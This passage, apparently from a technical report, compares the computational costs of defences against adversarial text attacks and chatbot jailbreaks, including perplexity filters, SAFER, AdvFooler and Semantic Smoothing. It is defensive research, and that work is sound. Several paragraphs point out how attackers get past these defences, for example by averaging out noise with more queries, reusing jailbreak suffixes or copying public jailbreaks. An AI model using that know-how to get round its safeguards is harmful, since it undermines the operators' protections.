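Responding to false alarms can take far more computation than running the filter. If a windowed perplexity filter flags 9% of harmless prompts and the service paraphrases them, the paraphrasing adds 4.5% to the chatbot's computation on average, 100 times as much as the filter's GPT-2 pass adds.

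When EDIT's quick detector flags a text, EDIT tries up to ten replacements from each of three sources for every suspicious word and runs the classifier on the results. The whole process took an average of 6.94 seconds per text in Sabir and colleagues' tests, where most texts were attacks. The detector wrongly flagged between 8% and 17.5% of harmless texts, with an average of 13%. At that average, replacing words would add about 0.9 seconds per harmless text, ten times as long as computing the detector's features. Lowering the false-positive rate would therefore save much more time than speeding up the detector.

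Human review of flagged prompts adds a large amount of staff time. A service with a million prompts a day and a false-positive rate of 9% would have 90,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, reading them would take 1,500 hours.

Counts of operations don't include the accuracy a defence loses on ordinary texts. A classifier that processes a million reviews a day makes 10,000 more mistakes for every percentage point of accuracy it loses. In Hoang and colleagues' test on news items, RanMASK lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%, about doubling the number of ordinary texts with the wrong label. RanMASK also lowered TextFooler's success rate from 61% to 39%, but the extra mistakes would occur every day, even without an attack.

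### Who pays

The defender has to run the defence on every input, while the attacker needs computation only when searching for a text that works. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, RS&V's 25 extra passes per text add up to 250,000 for each attack. TextFooler needs about 440 queries per IMDB review against an undefended BERT, and the best recent attack needs about 30.

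The defender must also run the defence on every query an attacker sends. In Hoang and colleagues' test on IMDB, SAFER cut TextFooler's success rate from 87% to 46% and nearly tripled its average number of queries, from 439 to 1,262. If SAFER uses 24 copies per query, which would fit the measured running time, those queries take about 30,000 classifier passes, 69 times as many as without the defence. Charging for each query or limiting the number of queries would shift some of this burden back to the attacker.

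AdvFooler, which adds noise to the classifier's internal values, offers the defender a better trade-off because it adds almost no computation to each query, while an attacker who wants to average out the noise has to send many more queries. An appendix to Hoang and colleagues' paper tests such attackers. On news items, TextFooler succeeded against AdvFooler 46% of the time without averaging. With averaging and the same query limit, its success rate fell to about 24%, because it used up its queries before finding a working text. With ten times the limit, it rose to about 56%. The defence therefore works only as long as the service can stop people from sending thousands of queries about one text.

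For chatbots, a perplexity filter can add more computation for the attacker than for the defender. In Boreiko and colleagues' test, an attacker who knew about a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity needed about 2 × 10¹⁷ more operations for a typical attack. If the service ran the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a separate filter, checking each 100-token prompt would take 1.4 × 10¹² operations. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the defender would use 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per attack, about a fourteenth of the attacker's extra computation. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can use the same suffix about 15 times, and even without reuse, the attacker's extra computation takes only minutes.

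Rewriting every prompt instead takes the defender more computation than the attacker. With seven copies and a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, Semantic Smoothing adds about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per attack at the same rate, roughly 150 times the computation of a typical unfiltered attack in Boreiko and colleagues' test. An attacker who copies a fluent jailbreak from a public website uses no computation to search for one.
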